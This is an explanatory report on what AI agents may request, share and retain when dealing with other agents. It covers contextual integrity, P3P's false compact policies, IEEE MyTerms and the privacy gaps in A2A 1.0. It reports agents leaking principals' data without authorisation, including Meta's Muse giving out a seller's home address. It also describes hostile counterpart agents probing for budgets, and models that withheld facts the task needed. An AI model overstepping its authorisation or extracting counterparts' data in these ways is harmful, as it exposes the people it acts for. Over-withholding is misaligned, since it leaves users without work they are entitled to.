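# Information-disclosure norms in protocols for agent-to-agent communication

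## What a disclosure norm between agents is

A disclosure norm is a rule about which data an AI agent may request, share or retain when it deals with another agent. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks such as reading mail, filling in forms, sending messages and paying for things. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Increasingly, the other party to an exchange is also an agent with a different principal, such as an airline's booking agent or an insurer's agent. This other party is called the counterpart agent. Two open protocols exist for such dealings. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents of different organisations pass each other tasks, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to outside tools and data.

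Agents need disclosure norms because they act for different principals. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* that a service provider's agent may be cooperative, self-interested or hostile. The assistant dealing with that agent has trouble telling which, because a hostile question usually looks like a routine one.

### One trip, five kinds of data

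Suppose a user asks her assistant to book a week in Lisbon, and a travel company's agent handles the sale. The assistant has her travel dates, her budget limit of €2,000, her passport number, her calendar and her health notes, which record a severe nut allergy and diabetes treated with insulin.

| The assistant holds | The booking needs | The company would also profit from | The company should never see |
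|---|---|---|---|
| Travel dates | Days of departure and return | How far she could move them | Her private reasons for going |
| Budget ceiling | Nothing: she accepts a price or refuses it | Any hint of what she could pay | The figure |
| Passport number | The number, once she has chosen an international flight | The number at the first enquiry | The number, if she only compares prices |
| Health notes | The allergy, for meals; a fridge in the room | A health profile, to sell insurance | The diabetes diagnosis, doses, doctors' names |
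| Calendar | Nothing beyond the dates | Her travel habits | Titles and guests of her appointments |

Some of these entries depend on timing. Sharing her passport number is improper on Monday, when she is comparing prices, but becomes necessary when she buys on Wednesday. Others depend on the level of detail. The hotel needs to know about the fridge, but not the reason for it. Abdelnabi and colleagues build their system around limiting detail, so it replaces a home address with "departing from the Paris area" and an exact age with "adult" before the assistant handles the information.

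The table illustrates two principles of data protection law. Data minimisation means using and passing on only the data that the task needs. Purpose limitation means using data only for the purpose that justified collecting it, or for a compatible one. The first depends on the second, since nobody can judge what is necessary until the purpose is set. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, warns in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter on AI agents, that organisations may define purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do. For example, a travel company that gives its purpose as "travel services" could probably defend most of the third column. The ICO also rules out giving an agent access to information merely because it might be useful later.

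### Requesting, sharing, retaining

A norm about requests binds the party that asks. In the example, the company's agent violates it by opening with a form for passport number, date of birth and "any medical conditions" before it has quoted a price. The agent can also violate it less obviously, by asking whether she could fly a day later, whether the trip is for work and whether she has looked at other offers. A human travel agent might ask any of these questions, but together the answers give a fair estimate of the budget ceiling. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this gradual extraction over many turns as the main threat, more than any single message.

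Agents can share too much even when nobody has asked for anything. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary applications, describes cooperative agents that leak information with no attacker present because they put more into a message than the task requires. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an agent can leak information. It may send the protected fact itself or more detail than the task requires, such as the whole health file instead of the allergy. It may reach too wide an audience, as when the allergy appears in a calendar invitation that goes to everyone on the trip. Or it may leave the fact out but send enough for the recipient to work it out. In the paper's pilot run of an agent called OpenClaw, 67 of the 87 privacy failures came on steps where the agent had done what the user wanted, so a successful booking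 does not show that the assistant kept the user's other information private.

The third route is harder to detect because the assistant never mentions diabetes. It asks for a fridge in the room, then for low-sugar meals, then whether the airline allows needles in hand luggage. Each request is harmless on its own, and the company's agent needs the information in each. But anyone who reads all three can infer the diagnosis, and a filter that searches outgoing messages for the word "diabetes" would miss them.

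Retention concerns what the recipient stores after the exchange, and for how long. The company needs the passport number to issue the ticket, but not three years later or in a file that its marketing department can read. Long storage also makes inference easier, since the company can combine the fridge request from this trip with the meal order from the next. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, as saying that when users later withdraw an agent's access, there is "no taking back" what it has already seen. He was speaking of people's own agents. The user is in a worse position with a counterpart agent, because the copy is stored on a stranger's computers, which her assistant cannot inspect.

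All three questions apply in both directions. The company's agent may have other customers' names and the lowest fare it is allowed to accept, and the assistant is no more entitled to that information than the company is to the calendar.

### Contextual integrity

Most researchers who study these failures borrow their idea of a proper information flow from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Her theory, contextual integrity, holds that a flow is proper when it fits the norms of the context the information came from. A context is a domain of social life, such as healthcare or education, with its own roles and purposes. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information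 passes, such as "with consent", "in confidence", "required by law" or "for sale"). All five have to fit the context's norms, and a description that omits one is ambiguous.

For example, an assistant (sender) tells a travel company's agent (recipient) that the user (subject) has a severe nut allergy (type), on her instruction and only so that the kitchen can prepare her meals (transmission principle). This flow is proper, and withholding the information would put her in danger. The travel company's agent later sells the same information to an insurer's agent, which uses it to set her premium. This second flow is improper because the sender, recipient and transmission principle have changed, even though the subject and type have not. Labeling the information "sensitive" or "not sensitive" would not distinguish the two flows.

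Nissenbaum rejects equating privacy with either secrecy or data minimisation. Telling the hotel that the trip marks a wedding anniversary fails minimisation, since the booking works without it, yet few people would call it a breach. Minimisation is easier to automate, but contextual integrity better matches what people object to.

The theory fits sharing best because its parameters describe a transfer, while retention concerns what happens afterwards. The transmission principle can include a deletion date, but Nissenbaum reports being increasingly persuaded by a colleague's proposal to add a parameter for use, partly because one company can obtain another's data by buying the company. On inference, she argues against the common assumption that anyone who properly holds harmless facts may freely use whatever can be inferred from them. Her example is the retailer Target, which identified pregnant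 customers from their purchases. She suggests that, if anything, the stricter norms for information about pregnancy should also apply to the shopping data. By that reasoning, the request for a fridge deserves some of the protection that the diagnosis does.

Two objections to the theory concern agents in particular. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the theory needs revising or replacing, given that an agent may work across many contexts at once and help shape the settings whose norms it is supposed to follow. Some argue that no settled norms yet exist to reason from. This seems overstated for the trip, because people have long bought holidays through human travel agents and have firm expectations about them. The objection is stronger where agents meet in settings with no human precedent.

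The other objection concerns the budget ceiling. *Loyal Agents* (2026) argues that contextual norms do not capture the threat from a counterpart whose interests oppose the principal's and which probes for facts to use against her. One could reply that haggling has its own norm, under which a buyer keeps her limit to herself, but that norm hardly covers the small true statements about dates and plans from which a seller can estimate the limit.

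### Why access control does not settle the matter

Conventional software protects privacy by controlling which users or programs may read which records. Bagdasaryan (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, observes that hand-written policies and permission prompts, though imperfect, were good enough for systems with limited agency in limited contexts. An assistant that books a trip legitimately needs to read the calendar to find a free week, but permission to read it doesn't settle what the assistant may repeat.

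Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, writes that a flatmate's agent should be able to ask Hylak's agent whether he has recently bought dish soap, but not what the most embarrassing thing he has ever bought is. Both answers come from the same list of orders through the same tool, so a permission on the tool can't allow one question and block the other. Mireshghallah, in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, describes a public demonstration in which OpenAI had ChatGPT organise a Secret Santa, a gift exchange where nobody is supposed to know who buys what. The model needed the full list to write the email, but it sent that list to everyone, with advice to keep the gifts a surprise.

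A user can give an agent information without specifying when the agent may share it, as a case from September 2026 shows. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As Sataua reports, Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and told him when he arrived that Robb was there, all without Robb's knowledge. The buyer was human, but the same norm would be at stake if he had been an agent. According to IT之家's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Guardian's coverage, Robb had entered the address as the pickup point but had never authorised Muse to give it to prospective buyers. However, a pickup point is of little use unless a buyer eventually learns it. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) left open whether Muse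 had exceeded its permissions or acted on authority it already had. In Nissenbaum's terms, Robb had supplied the type of information and a class of recipients, but nobody had fixed a transmission principle, such as sharing the address only after Robb accepts an offer.

### Where a norm can sit

A norm can be built into the message format. If the format for a price enquiry has no field for a passport number, a valid enquiry cannot carry one. Abdelnabi and colleagues' system converts each message from the outside agent into a closed set of fields, such as room type and price per night. An ordinary program with no language model in it then checks every value and deletes whatever has no field, so a question about the user's budget cannot get through. This is the firmest enforcement available, but it works only for what the designers foresaw, in a domain as narrow as travel planning. Data can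 still leak if the format includes a free-text field or requires data that the task does not need. The format also cannot control what the recipient later does with the data in a valid message.

A norm can also be written into a signed statement of terms, for example that the company will delete the passport number thirty days after the return flight. The signature lets anyone check later who agreed to the terms and that nobody has altered the text since. This evidence can't prevent a breach by itself, so its value depends on someone being willing to act on one.

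Of the four, only the agent's own judgment can deal with a question no one anticipated. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a module that makes an agent list the five parameters of each intended flow and decide whether to allow it. The module reduced leaks but did not eliminate them. In separate work, Microsoft's researchers prompted models to reason about disclosure before answering, and the models sometimes withheld facts that the task required. Further training largely fixed this. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to treat sensitive facts as shareable after seeing other agents disclose things, so a counterpart could weaken an assistant's judgment by making disclosures of its own.

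Contract and law cover the most. They can govern retention on the company's own computers, where the format and the assistant's judgment usually have no effect. They bind the organisation, which the ICO holds responsible however much its agent decides alone. But they take effect late, through complaints, damages and fines, and only after somebody notices a breach. The ICO expects breaches to become harder to notice as agents exchange data out of human sight. Software can also check some legal norms. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) cites earlier work that expressed norms from legislation in temporal logic, which a program can check.

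### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Technical standards use a few capitalised words to show how binding each rule is. Bradner (1997) defined these words in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MUST NOT marks an absolute prohibition. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but the implementer has to understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY means that the item is truly optional. A later amendment limits these meanings to the capitalised forms, as What the Spec's *How the IETF works* notes, so a lower-case "must" does not have the defined meaning.

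The choice of word matters to the traveller. If a booking standard read "the assistant MUST send a date of birth", an assistant that withheld it would violate the standard. If it read "MAY send", the company's agent would have to work with assistants that never send one, because Bradner requires software with an optional feature to work with software that lacks it. "The company's agent SHOULD delete passport numbers after travel" would let the company keep the numbers if it had considered the consequences.

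Bradner also tells specification writers to use these words sparingly, and only where interoperation requires them or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. Excessive retention does not break interoperation, because two agents can complete a booking even if one of them keeps the passport number indefinitely. A MUST on retention therefore has to be justified by potential harm. Even then, it is absolute only within the specification. A company whose agent ignores it has a non-conforming product, and any further consequences for the company depend on contract or law.

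## Machine-readable privacy terms in P3P and MyTerms

Before the assistant hands over a passport number, it needs to know what the travel company does with passport numbers. Companies publish this information in privacy policies, which few customers read. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) tried to put it into code that a browser could check. Its Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) became an official recommendation on 16 April 2002, and W3C (2002) described it as a standard set of multiple-choice questions about a site's privacy practices. P3P failed, but under a standard published in January 2026 and nicknamed MyTerms, the customer's agent instead offers the terms and the company's agent responds.

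### How a P3P policy worked

A browser that supported P3P first looked at a fixed address on the website for an index file, which gave the location of the policy for each part of the site. The browser then fetched the policy and compared it with the user's settings. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a shopper, Claudia, who reaches a checkout page that asks for her telephone number. If she has set her browser to warn her whenever a site asks for the number, it shows a message. If she has set it to warn her only when the shop would pass the number on or use it for something besides her order, she sees no message and completes the purchase.

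Each policy consisted of statements. A statement named some types of data and gave their purpose, recipients and retention, choosing from fixed lists.

P3P defined twelve purposes for using data. `current` covered whatever the user had asked for, such as an order. `admin` meant running and securing the site, `develop` meant research on the service or its market, and `tailoring` meant adapting the site during a single visit. Four values covered profiling. `pseudo-analysis` and `individual-analysis` meant using a profile for research, while `pseudo-decision` and `individual-decision` meant acting on it, for instance by recommending a product. The `pseudo-` values applied to profiles under a code number, and the `individual-` values to profiles tied to a name. `contact` was marketing by email or post, `telemarketing` was marketing by telephone, and `historical` was archiving under a law or policy.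 `other-purpose` required a written explanation. A company could mark any purpose except `current` as opt-in or opt-out. If it did neither, the user had no choice.

The six recipient values were, in order, `ours` (the company and firms that process data only on its behalf), `delivery` (delivery firms that may also use the data in other ways), `same` (firms with comparable practices), `other-recipient` (firms accountable to the company but with different practices), `unrelated` (firms whose practices the company does not know) and `public`.

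Retention took one of five values. `no-retention` meant that the company destroyed the data after a single online interaction. `stated-purpose` meant that it discarded the data as soon as the purpose allowed. `legal-requirement` meant that it kept the data longer because of a law or possible liability, `business-practices` meant that it kept the data for a period it set itself, and `indefinitely` meant that there was no fixed limit.

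The travel company's policy might contain these five statements:

| Data (P3P category) | Purpose | Recipient | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, dates, payment record (physical, purchase) | `current` | `ours`; `other-recipient`: airline, hotel | `legal-requirement`, while she can dispute the charge |
| Passport number (government) | `current` | `ours`; `other-recipient`: airline | `stated-purpose` |
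| Nut allergy (health) | `current` | `ours`; `other-recipient`: airline, hotel | `stated-purpose` |
| Pages viewed (navigation) | `individual-decision`, opt-out | `ours` | `business-practices` |
| Email address for offers (online) | `contact`, opt-in | `ours`; `same`, opt-in | `indefinitely` |

A P3P policy declared only what a company did with data, and leaving out a purpose counted as a promise not to use the data for it. Different pages could also have different policies. The company could list passport numbers in the policy for its checkout page and omit them from the policy for pages where customers compare prices, which comes close to the rule the traveller wants.

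P3P's vocabulary did not fit other parts of her problem. The nut allergy and the diabetes diagnosis both fall under "health", and her budget ceiling has no obvious category. The retention values contained no dates. The three middle values required the company to have a timetable for destroying the data, but the timetable belonged in the prose policy, so a browser could not distinguish a thirty-day limit from a three-year one.

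### The short form and what Internet Explorer rewarded

To save time, a site could also send a summary, called a compact policy, in the HTTP headers, the technical lines that accompany a web page. It covered only cookies (small files that a site stores in the browser to recognise it later) and data linked to them. Each P3P value became a three-letter token, with a final "i" for opt-in or "o" for opt-out. If the travel company linked a cookie to the customer's whole record, its compact policy would read:

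`CAO CUR IVDo CONi OUR OTR SAMi STP LEG BUS IND PHY PUR GOV HEA NAV ONL`

`CAO` means that the user can see her contact details and some other records. `GOV` stands for the passport number and `IND` for indefinite retention. In the full policy, only the email address is kept indefinitely, but the compact string doesn't show this, so a browser could also interpret it to mean that the company keeps the passport number forever. Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues added brackets in version 1.1 to separate the statements. That version never became a recommendation because too few software makers supported it.

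Internet Explorer 6, released in August 2001, made its cookie decisions from this summary. Microsoft (2001) called a cookie "unsatisfactory" if its compact policy declared secondary uses of identifiable data without giving the user a choice. Microsoft's *Internet Explorer Privacy Features* sets out the default treatment, which differed between the site the user was visiting and third parties, such as advertisers with content on the page:

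| Compact policy | Cookie from the site itself | Cookie from a third party |
|---|---|---|
| None | Browser keeps it, for use on that site only | Browser blocks it |
| Unsatisfactory | Browser deletes it after the session | Browser blocks it |
| Acceptable | Browser accepts it | Browser accepts it |

The browser blocked cookies from advertisers that sent no policy or honestly declared unrestricted profiling, but allowed them from advertisers that sent an acceptable policy string, even if the string was false.

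Ben Wright proposed that websites send an acceptable compact policy with an extra token that disowned the rest. Browsers would ignore the extra token because the specification required them to ignore any token they did not recognise. Lorrie Cranor (2002), who chaired the P3P working group, replied on a public mailing list that the extra token in effect meant "just kidding". She called the proposal a clear violation of the specification and said many people thought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, would regard it as deceptive.

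### The Carnegie Mellon study

In August 2010, Leon, Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured how often compact policies were wrong. For *Token Attempt* (2010), their program visited 55,636 web addresses and collected compact policies from 33,139 sites. Most of the addresses came from the records of a search engine built around P3P, so the study shows how accurate the policies were but gives little evidence of how common they were.

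The program looked for three kinds of error: tokens that do not exist, missing required tokens, and tokens that contradict each other. It found at least one error in 11,176 policies, or 34%. The most common error was a missing token, in 6,402 policies. Another 3,839 contained invalid tokens. A few hosts with many sites inflated the total, and the error rate fell to 24% when the researchers counted by domain. Popular sites and sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe did no better. Among the hundred most visited sites, 21 of the 48 with compact policies had errors, as did 134 of the 391 sites with TRUSTe seals.

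Some of these errors were innocent, as when administrators swapped letters or used a token from an early draft. Others are hard to explain as mistakes. Amazon's whole policy was the meaningless token `AMZN`, and in 2009 Facebook's had been `HONK`. Internet Explorer's default settings accepted about 98% of the faulty policies.

The researchers also traced identical policies to their sources. Microsoft's support site had recommended `CAO PSA OUR`, which lacks required tokens, to developers whose pages broke when the browser mistook their own content for a third party's. The researchers found this string 2,756 times. A blog post on the O'Reilly technology site had recommended a different string that would work under any privacy setting, and 4,360 sites used it. It contained no formal error, so it did not count towards the 34%. Leon and colleagues looked for privacy policies on 30 of those sites.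 They found none on fifteen, and none of the policies on the other fifteen matched the string. The error count therefore probably understates how many P3P policies were false.

### Why P3P failed

P3P's complexity may be part of the explanation. Leon and colleagues cite earlier work, also led by Cranor, that found syntax errors in 73% of 14,720 full policies. Complexity probably encouraged copying too, since an administrator could fix a broken page by pasting in one line. But better editing tools would only have made policies valid, and the O'Reilly string was already valid.

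Another explanation is that too few browsers used P3P. According to Digiday, the original plan was for browsers and sites to negotiate automatically over data in return for content and services. The designers dropped this plan, and apart from rudimentary support in Internet Explorer and Mozilla, browsers did not widely adopt P3P, so sites had little reason to use it. This explains why many sites never published a policy, but not why others published false ones, since those sites were responding to a browser that did use P3P. If more browsers had used the same filter, more sites would presumably have copied strings.

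The lack of any penalty best explains the false policies. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding. The specification required compact policies to be in good faith but provided no way to check them. By 2010 the FTC had acted against companies over deceptive privacy policies in prose, but never over a machine-readable one. Internet Explorer imposed no penalty either. Versions 10 and 11 added an option to reject policies with undefined tokens, a checkbox in the advanced settings (Microsoft, 2013). Even with the box ticked, Internet Explorer would have accepted the O'Reilly string. Microsoft later removed P3P from Windows 10, and W3C retired the specification in 2018.

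P3P's defenders never claimed that it would enforce anything. Alexander Dix, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Brandenburg, called it "necessary but not sufficient" in a statement published with W3C's announcement, and said that it could operate within a framework of legislation and contracts. Jules Polonetsky, then chief privacy officer of the advertising company DoubleClick, argued that having to answer P3P's questions changed how businesses behaved. He said that many had started deleting data because they had to declare that they kept it forever.

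Polonetsky's claim is plausible, but it came from a company that depended on cookies, and he offered no figures. The 2010 sample is weak evidence against him. In that sample, 67% of compact policies still declared indefinite retention, but many sites had copied the O'Reilly string, which contains the token for it. The Carnegie Mellon study gives P3P's defenders a better argument. Prose policies can be false too, and nobody could have checked 33,139 of them for contradictions in a month. P3P made some false statements easy to find, but no one with the power to punish them looked for them.

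### The MyTerms exchange

Under P3P, the company wrote the terms and the customer could only accept or reject them. Under standard 7012 from IEEE, a professional association of engineers, the customer offers a contract instead (IEEE, 2026). IEEE approved the standard on 4 November 2025, which is why its official name is IEEE 7012-2025, and published it on 20 January 2026. The nickname MyTerms comes from Customer Commons, a nonprofit that worked on the standard and hosts the draft agreements. IEEE uses "shall" for requirements, where the internet standards use "MUST".

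For the Lisbon trip, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The traveller chooses her terms in advance from a public list of standard agreements, which a neutral organisation maintains. Suppose her first choice is SD-BASE, which allows the company to deliver the service and nothing else. Her second choice is SD-BASE-AT, which also lets the company analyse and track her use of its service.
2. Her assistant asks whether the company's agent supports the standard. If it does, the assistant proposes SD-BASE before either side sends any data.
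3. The company's agent accepts, rejects, or replies with one alternative from the same list.
4. If the reply is SD-BASE-AT, the assistant accepts, because she has approved it. It would also accept SD-BASE-A, which allows analysis without tracking. It refuses SD-BASE-ATP, which adds profiling, and the exchange ends there, since the standard allows only one counter-offer.
5. If they agree, both agents sign electronically and each stores an identical copy that neither can alter. If they do not, the traveller's agent records the refusal, with the date, the time and the company's name.

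If a company refuses a person's privacy terms, the person can go to another company or deal with this one anyway. The company is not allowed to bar them from information or services that are free or public.

IEEE argues that the single counter-offer pressures the company, which has to state its best acceptable terms at once and loses the agreement if it asks for too much. But the rule could work against the traveller. A company that answers every SD-BASE offer with SD-BASE-AT will get permission to track everyone who listed SD-BASE-AT as a second choice, and will lose only the customers who didn't. She would do better to list no second choice unless she is indifferent to tracking.

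### The roster and the record

The standard's annex has a sample list of thirteen agreements. Ten cover the delivery of a service, with different combinations of analysis, tracking, profiling, sharing anonymised data with third parties, and data portability (a person's right to take their data elsewhere). The other three cover one-time contributions of data to announce what a person wants to buy, to train AI, or to serve the public good. Each agreement forbids anything it does not expressly allow.

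This is much simpler than P3P, partly because it leaves out so much. Under the annex, a person provides only the data the service requires, but the agreements deliberately omit the precise data for each purpose. SD-BASE therefore doesn't settle whether the company's agent may ask for a passport number before quoting a price, so the assistant would have to judge that itself.

The annex goes further than P3P on retention by requiring the company to delete all personal data when the agreement ends, unless national rules require it to keep some. However, these agreements are meant for continuing relationships. If the contract lasts as long as her customer account, the company could keep her passport number for years after the return flight. The sample terms are also not a binding part of the standard, and they still contain mistakes. For example, the annex explains the symbols in its table twice,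 and data portability under SD-BASE is compulsory according to one explanation but optional according to the other. Two agents that followed different explanations would sign the same contract but disagree about what it required.

The signed record contains the terms, time, date, location and a unique contract number. The parties can appear under pseudonyms, but the record must include an IP address. The traveller's agent must be able to send a disputed agreement to an auditor, a regulator or a lawyer. Under P3P, a company could change its header the next day, so a customer would have needed her own copy to prove what the company had promised.

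MyTerms covers only contracts between a person and an organisation, so it would not apply if the travel company's agent dealt with a hotel's agent. It also gives the company no way to protect its own secrets, such as the lowest fare it would accept.

### What MyTerms fixes and what it leaves

Meaningless policies like `HONK` should disappear, because the company's agent can only choose from a shared list and the assistant ends the exchange if it receives any other terms. The short list also removes most of the complexity. In a dispute, the customer can rely on a signed contract, in addition to any liability for false statements under data protection law.

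But a company can sign SD-BASE and sell her data anyway, without her assistant noticing. Under the standard, her agent's "auditor" function tracks which auditors and regulators have received copies of her agreements, but it does not examine how the company uses her data. Any scheme in which one party describes its own conduct has the same problem. Software can check that a statement is well formed and consistent with the company's other statements. To find out whether it is true, someone has to observe the conduct or its effects, such as an insurer knowing about an allergy that she told only to the travel company.

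Internet Explorer relied on sites' P3P statements without checking them, which gave sites a reason to make false ones. If assistants start to avoid companies that refuse SD-BASE, dishonest companies will likewise have a reason to sign it without changing their practices. The signed copy is an improvement on P3P because it makes such a company easier to pursue once someone has caught it, but it doesn't help anyone detect the violation. Even then, a single customer will rarely find a lawsuit over one misused email address worth the cost.

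Adoption is the more immediate problem. A major browser supported P3P by blocking cookies from third parties that had no P3P policy, but MyTerms has no comparable way to press companies to adopt it. As of 2026, there is little public sign that companies are using it. IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* describes a follow-up activity under the MyTerms name. In ProjectVRM's *Making a New News Business*, Doc Searls, who chaired the working group, imagines personal agents ranging from browser plug-ins to private AI agents. Shortly before the launch, however, he wrote that the tools and services still had to be developed. ProjectVRM lists A2A among the protocols that might carry the terms. Developers would have to add the terms as an extension, because the Agent Card, the file in which an A2A agent publishes its identity and skills, has no field for them.

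## What A2A and MCP say about data

Google released A2A, one of the protocols that might carry MyTerms, on 9 April 2025 (Bhagwat, 2026, *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*). It then gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. In August 2026 A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that also houses MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services.

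Version 1.0 has detailed rules on how agents exchange messages and very few on what the recipient may do with the contents.

### The booking in A2A 1.0

In A2A, the client sends requests and the server answers them. For the Lisbon trip, the traveller's assistant is the client and the travel company's agent is the server. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses MUST, SHOULD and MAY as Bradner defines them.

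The assistant first fetches the company's public Agent Card, usually from a fixed address on its website. The company learns little from this except that someone requested the card. Every server MUST make a card available, with the agent's name, description, version, address, capabilities and skills. For each skill, the company writes a description and can list the file formats it accepts, such as plain text or JSON. No field lists the facts a skill needs, so the assistant can't tell whether "book a flight" requires a passport number unless the company says so in the description. Naming the organisation behind the agent is optional. The company MAY sign the card, and the assistant SHOULD verify a signature before trusting it, though a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the description is accurate.

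**Extended Agent Card.** A company can offer a fuller card to clients that log in. It may contain extra skills, usage limits or settings for a particular user, and the company may vary it from one client to the next. Login is compulsory here, so the traveller may have to identify herself before she has chosen anything. How much she reveals depends on the login scheme. The specification's sample card, for an imaginary route planner, asks for a Google login that includes the user's profile and email address, which seems a lot for driving directions. (Researchers have also proposed Agent Cards with selective disclosure, which would let an agent reveal only some of the signed facts.)

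**Message.** The assistant now asks for the price of a return flight on the traveller's dates. A message MUST have an ID, a sender role and at least one part, which can be text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. A2A doesn't restrict the content, so the message would still be valid if the assistant attached the whole calendar. Abdelnabi and colleagues could use a closed set of fields because their system only had to plan travel, whereas A2A has to work for any task.

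The company's agent can answer a simple question with a message. For longer work, it creates a **task**, which is a record with an ID, a status, any results and, optionally, a history of the messages. It also decides which messages go into the history. Under the specification, clients should not rely on finding a message there later, but they have no way to ask the company's agent to leave one out.

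A **context ID** groups related messages and tasks. If the assistant reuses Monday's context ID on Wednesday, the company's agent MAY draw on all of Monday's conversation, including any remark that the traveller could fly a day later. The assistant can avoid this by leaving the ID out, although the company can still link the two conversations if the traveller logs in to the same account. Agents MAY delete old contexts and SHOULD document any policy for doing so, but the specification doesn't settle where.

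**Request for further input.** When the company's agent needs another fact, it sets the task's status to "input required" and can attach a question. In the specification's example, the client asks for a flight and the agent asks where from and where to. The question is ordinary text, and the agent doesn't have to give a reason or mark which answers are optional. The assistant may answer from its own records without consulting the user, refuse in a further message, or cancel the task.

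The rules are stricter when the agent needs authorisation, for example a token that lets it use another service on her behalf. It MUST then explain what it needs, unless the parties have settled this beforehand. By default it also MUST arrange to receive the credential outside the A2A conversation. The A2A Protocol specification sets this default because a credential passed through a chain of agents is exposed to each of them. A passport number is exposed in the same way, but no comparable rule covers it.

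**Artifact.** The company's agent returns the ticket and itinerary as artifacts, A2A's term for the results of a task. Agents SHOULD return results in artifacts, not in messages. One example in the specification delivers a file as a web link with an access token in the address. If the company sent tickets that way, anyone with the link could probably open the tickets. Artifacts have no expiry field.

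If the traveller is waiting for a fare to drop, her assistant can give the company a web address for push notifications. Each notification may contain only the new status or the whole task with its history. The company's agent MUST include the login credentials that the assistant supplied for this purpose, and the assistant MUST check them. A2A requires encryption for production traffic in general (MUST) but only recommends it for notification addresses (SHOULD). The assistant chooses the address, so it can avoid this gap by choosing an encrypted one.

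Once the trip is over, the assistant can delete these notification settings, and the company's agent MUST then remove them permanently. This is the only one of A2A's eleven operations that deletes anything, so there is none for deleting a task, a message or an artifact. Cancelling a task stops the work but doesn't oblige the company to erase the record.

### Who may see a task and what the company keeps

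Under the specification's security section, a server MUST check authorisation on every request and MUST return only tasks that the client may see. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the check comes before any query that might reveal whether a task exists. If another customer's assistant guessed the ID of the Lisbon booking, it should therefore get the same "not found" error as for an ID that the company never issued.

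These rules restrict outsiders who send A2A requests, not the company itself. Each company defines its own authorisation model, which may be based on users, roles, projects or whole organisations, so a company could give its marketing department's agent access to every booking and still conform. The rules also don't cover an employee who opens the database directly, because that involves no A2A request.

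A parameter called `historyLength` limits how many messages the server returns, which saves bandwidth, but it doesn't limit what the server retains. Suppose the assistant sends the passport number and sets `historyLength` to 0. The server's reply then contains no history. If the assistant asks for the same task a minute later with `historyLength` set to 10, the reply may include the passport number, because the server had stored it.

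Under the heading "Data Privacy", the A2A Protocol specification has four rules:

- Agents MUST comply with applicable data protection regulations.
- They SHOULD provide a way for users to request deletion of their data.
- They SHOULD implement "appropriate" retention policies.
- They SHOULD minimise the logging of sensitive or personal information.

The MUST requirement to obey the law adds little, since companies have to do that anyway. The three recommendations are sensible, but a client can't check whether a company follows them. An "appropriate" retention period could be thirty days or ten years, and the company doesn't have to publish its policy. The rule on auditing is firmer, stating that logs MUST NOT include credentials or personal data "unless required and properly protected". But the specification doesn't define who decides what is required, and a company that wants detailed logs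 will presumably decide that this data is required.

### The missing privacy fields

One criticism of A2A, from June 2025, was that the Agent Card has no privacy fields. This is still true of version 1.0. The card has fourteen top-level fields, and none of them states a purpose, a recipient or a retention period. P3P had a field for each in 2002. The nearest provisions elsewhere in the specification don't fill the gap:

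| What the assistant needs to know | Nearest provision in A2A 1.0 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts a skill needs | `inputModes`, a list of file formats | The facts themselves |
| What the company will use them for | The skill's `description`, in free text | Any limit on other uses |
| Who else will receive them | `provider`, an optional field for the organisation behind the agent | The hotel, the insurer and any other recipient |
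| How long the company will keep them | Recommendations to have a retention policy and to document when contexts expire | A period, or a field to put it in |
| How to have them deleted | A recommendation to accept deletion requests | An operation that makes the request |

Onward sharing is the hardest of these to discover in any other way. One of A2A's guiding principles is "opaque execution", meaning agents can work together without showing each other their plans or tools. The travel company's agent can act as a client of the hotel's agent, and the traveller's assistant will see only the finished itinerary.

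A defender of A2A can reasonably reply that a transport standard should leave policy to extensions and contracts. Many A2A agents work for the same company, where a retention field in every card would be unnecessary. Privacy law differs between countries, and a fixed vocabulary becomes outdated, as P3P's did. A2A also has a working extension mechanism. A company lists each extension in its Agent Card by web address, with any parameters it needs, and the two agents put the extra data in the `metadata` of their messages.

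*Confidential Agent Messaging*, a draft from August 2026, argues that existing agent protocols carry no "machine-enforceable constraints on how a recipient may use the data conveyed". It proposes an A2A extension in which agents use an end-to-end encrypted channel to send a signed message envelope with a stated purpose and an expiry date. A traveller's assistant could mark a passport number "for ticketing, until the return flight", and the signature would make those terms hard to deny afterwards. But the booking company's agent has to read the number to book, and after that the expiry date works only if the company's software enforces it.

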